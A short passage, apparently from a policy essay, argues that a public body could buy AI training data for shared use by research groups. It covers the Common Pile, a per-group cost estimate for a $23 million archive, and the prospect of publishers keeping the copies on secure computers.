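Shared datasets would make that computing more useful. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, argue that open collections also limit what commercial sellers can charge. One such collection, the Common Pile, is a poor substitute for recent news or books, but a public body could buy those for everyone. Any number of research groups can use the same archive at once, as inventors could with AT&T's patents after 1956. If an archive cost $23 million, which is what Wiley charged one AI company, and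 500 groups used it, the cost would be $46,000 per group. Publishers would probably insist that the copies stay on secure computers, so researchers could inspect the data and train on it but not publish it.
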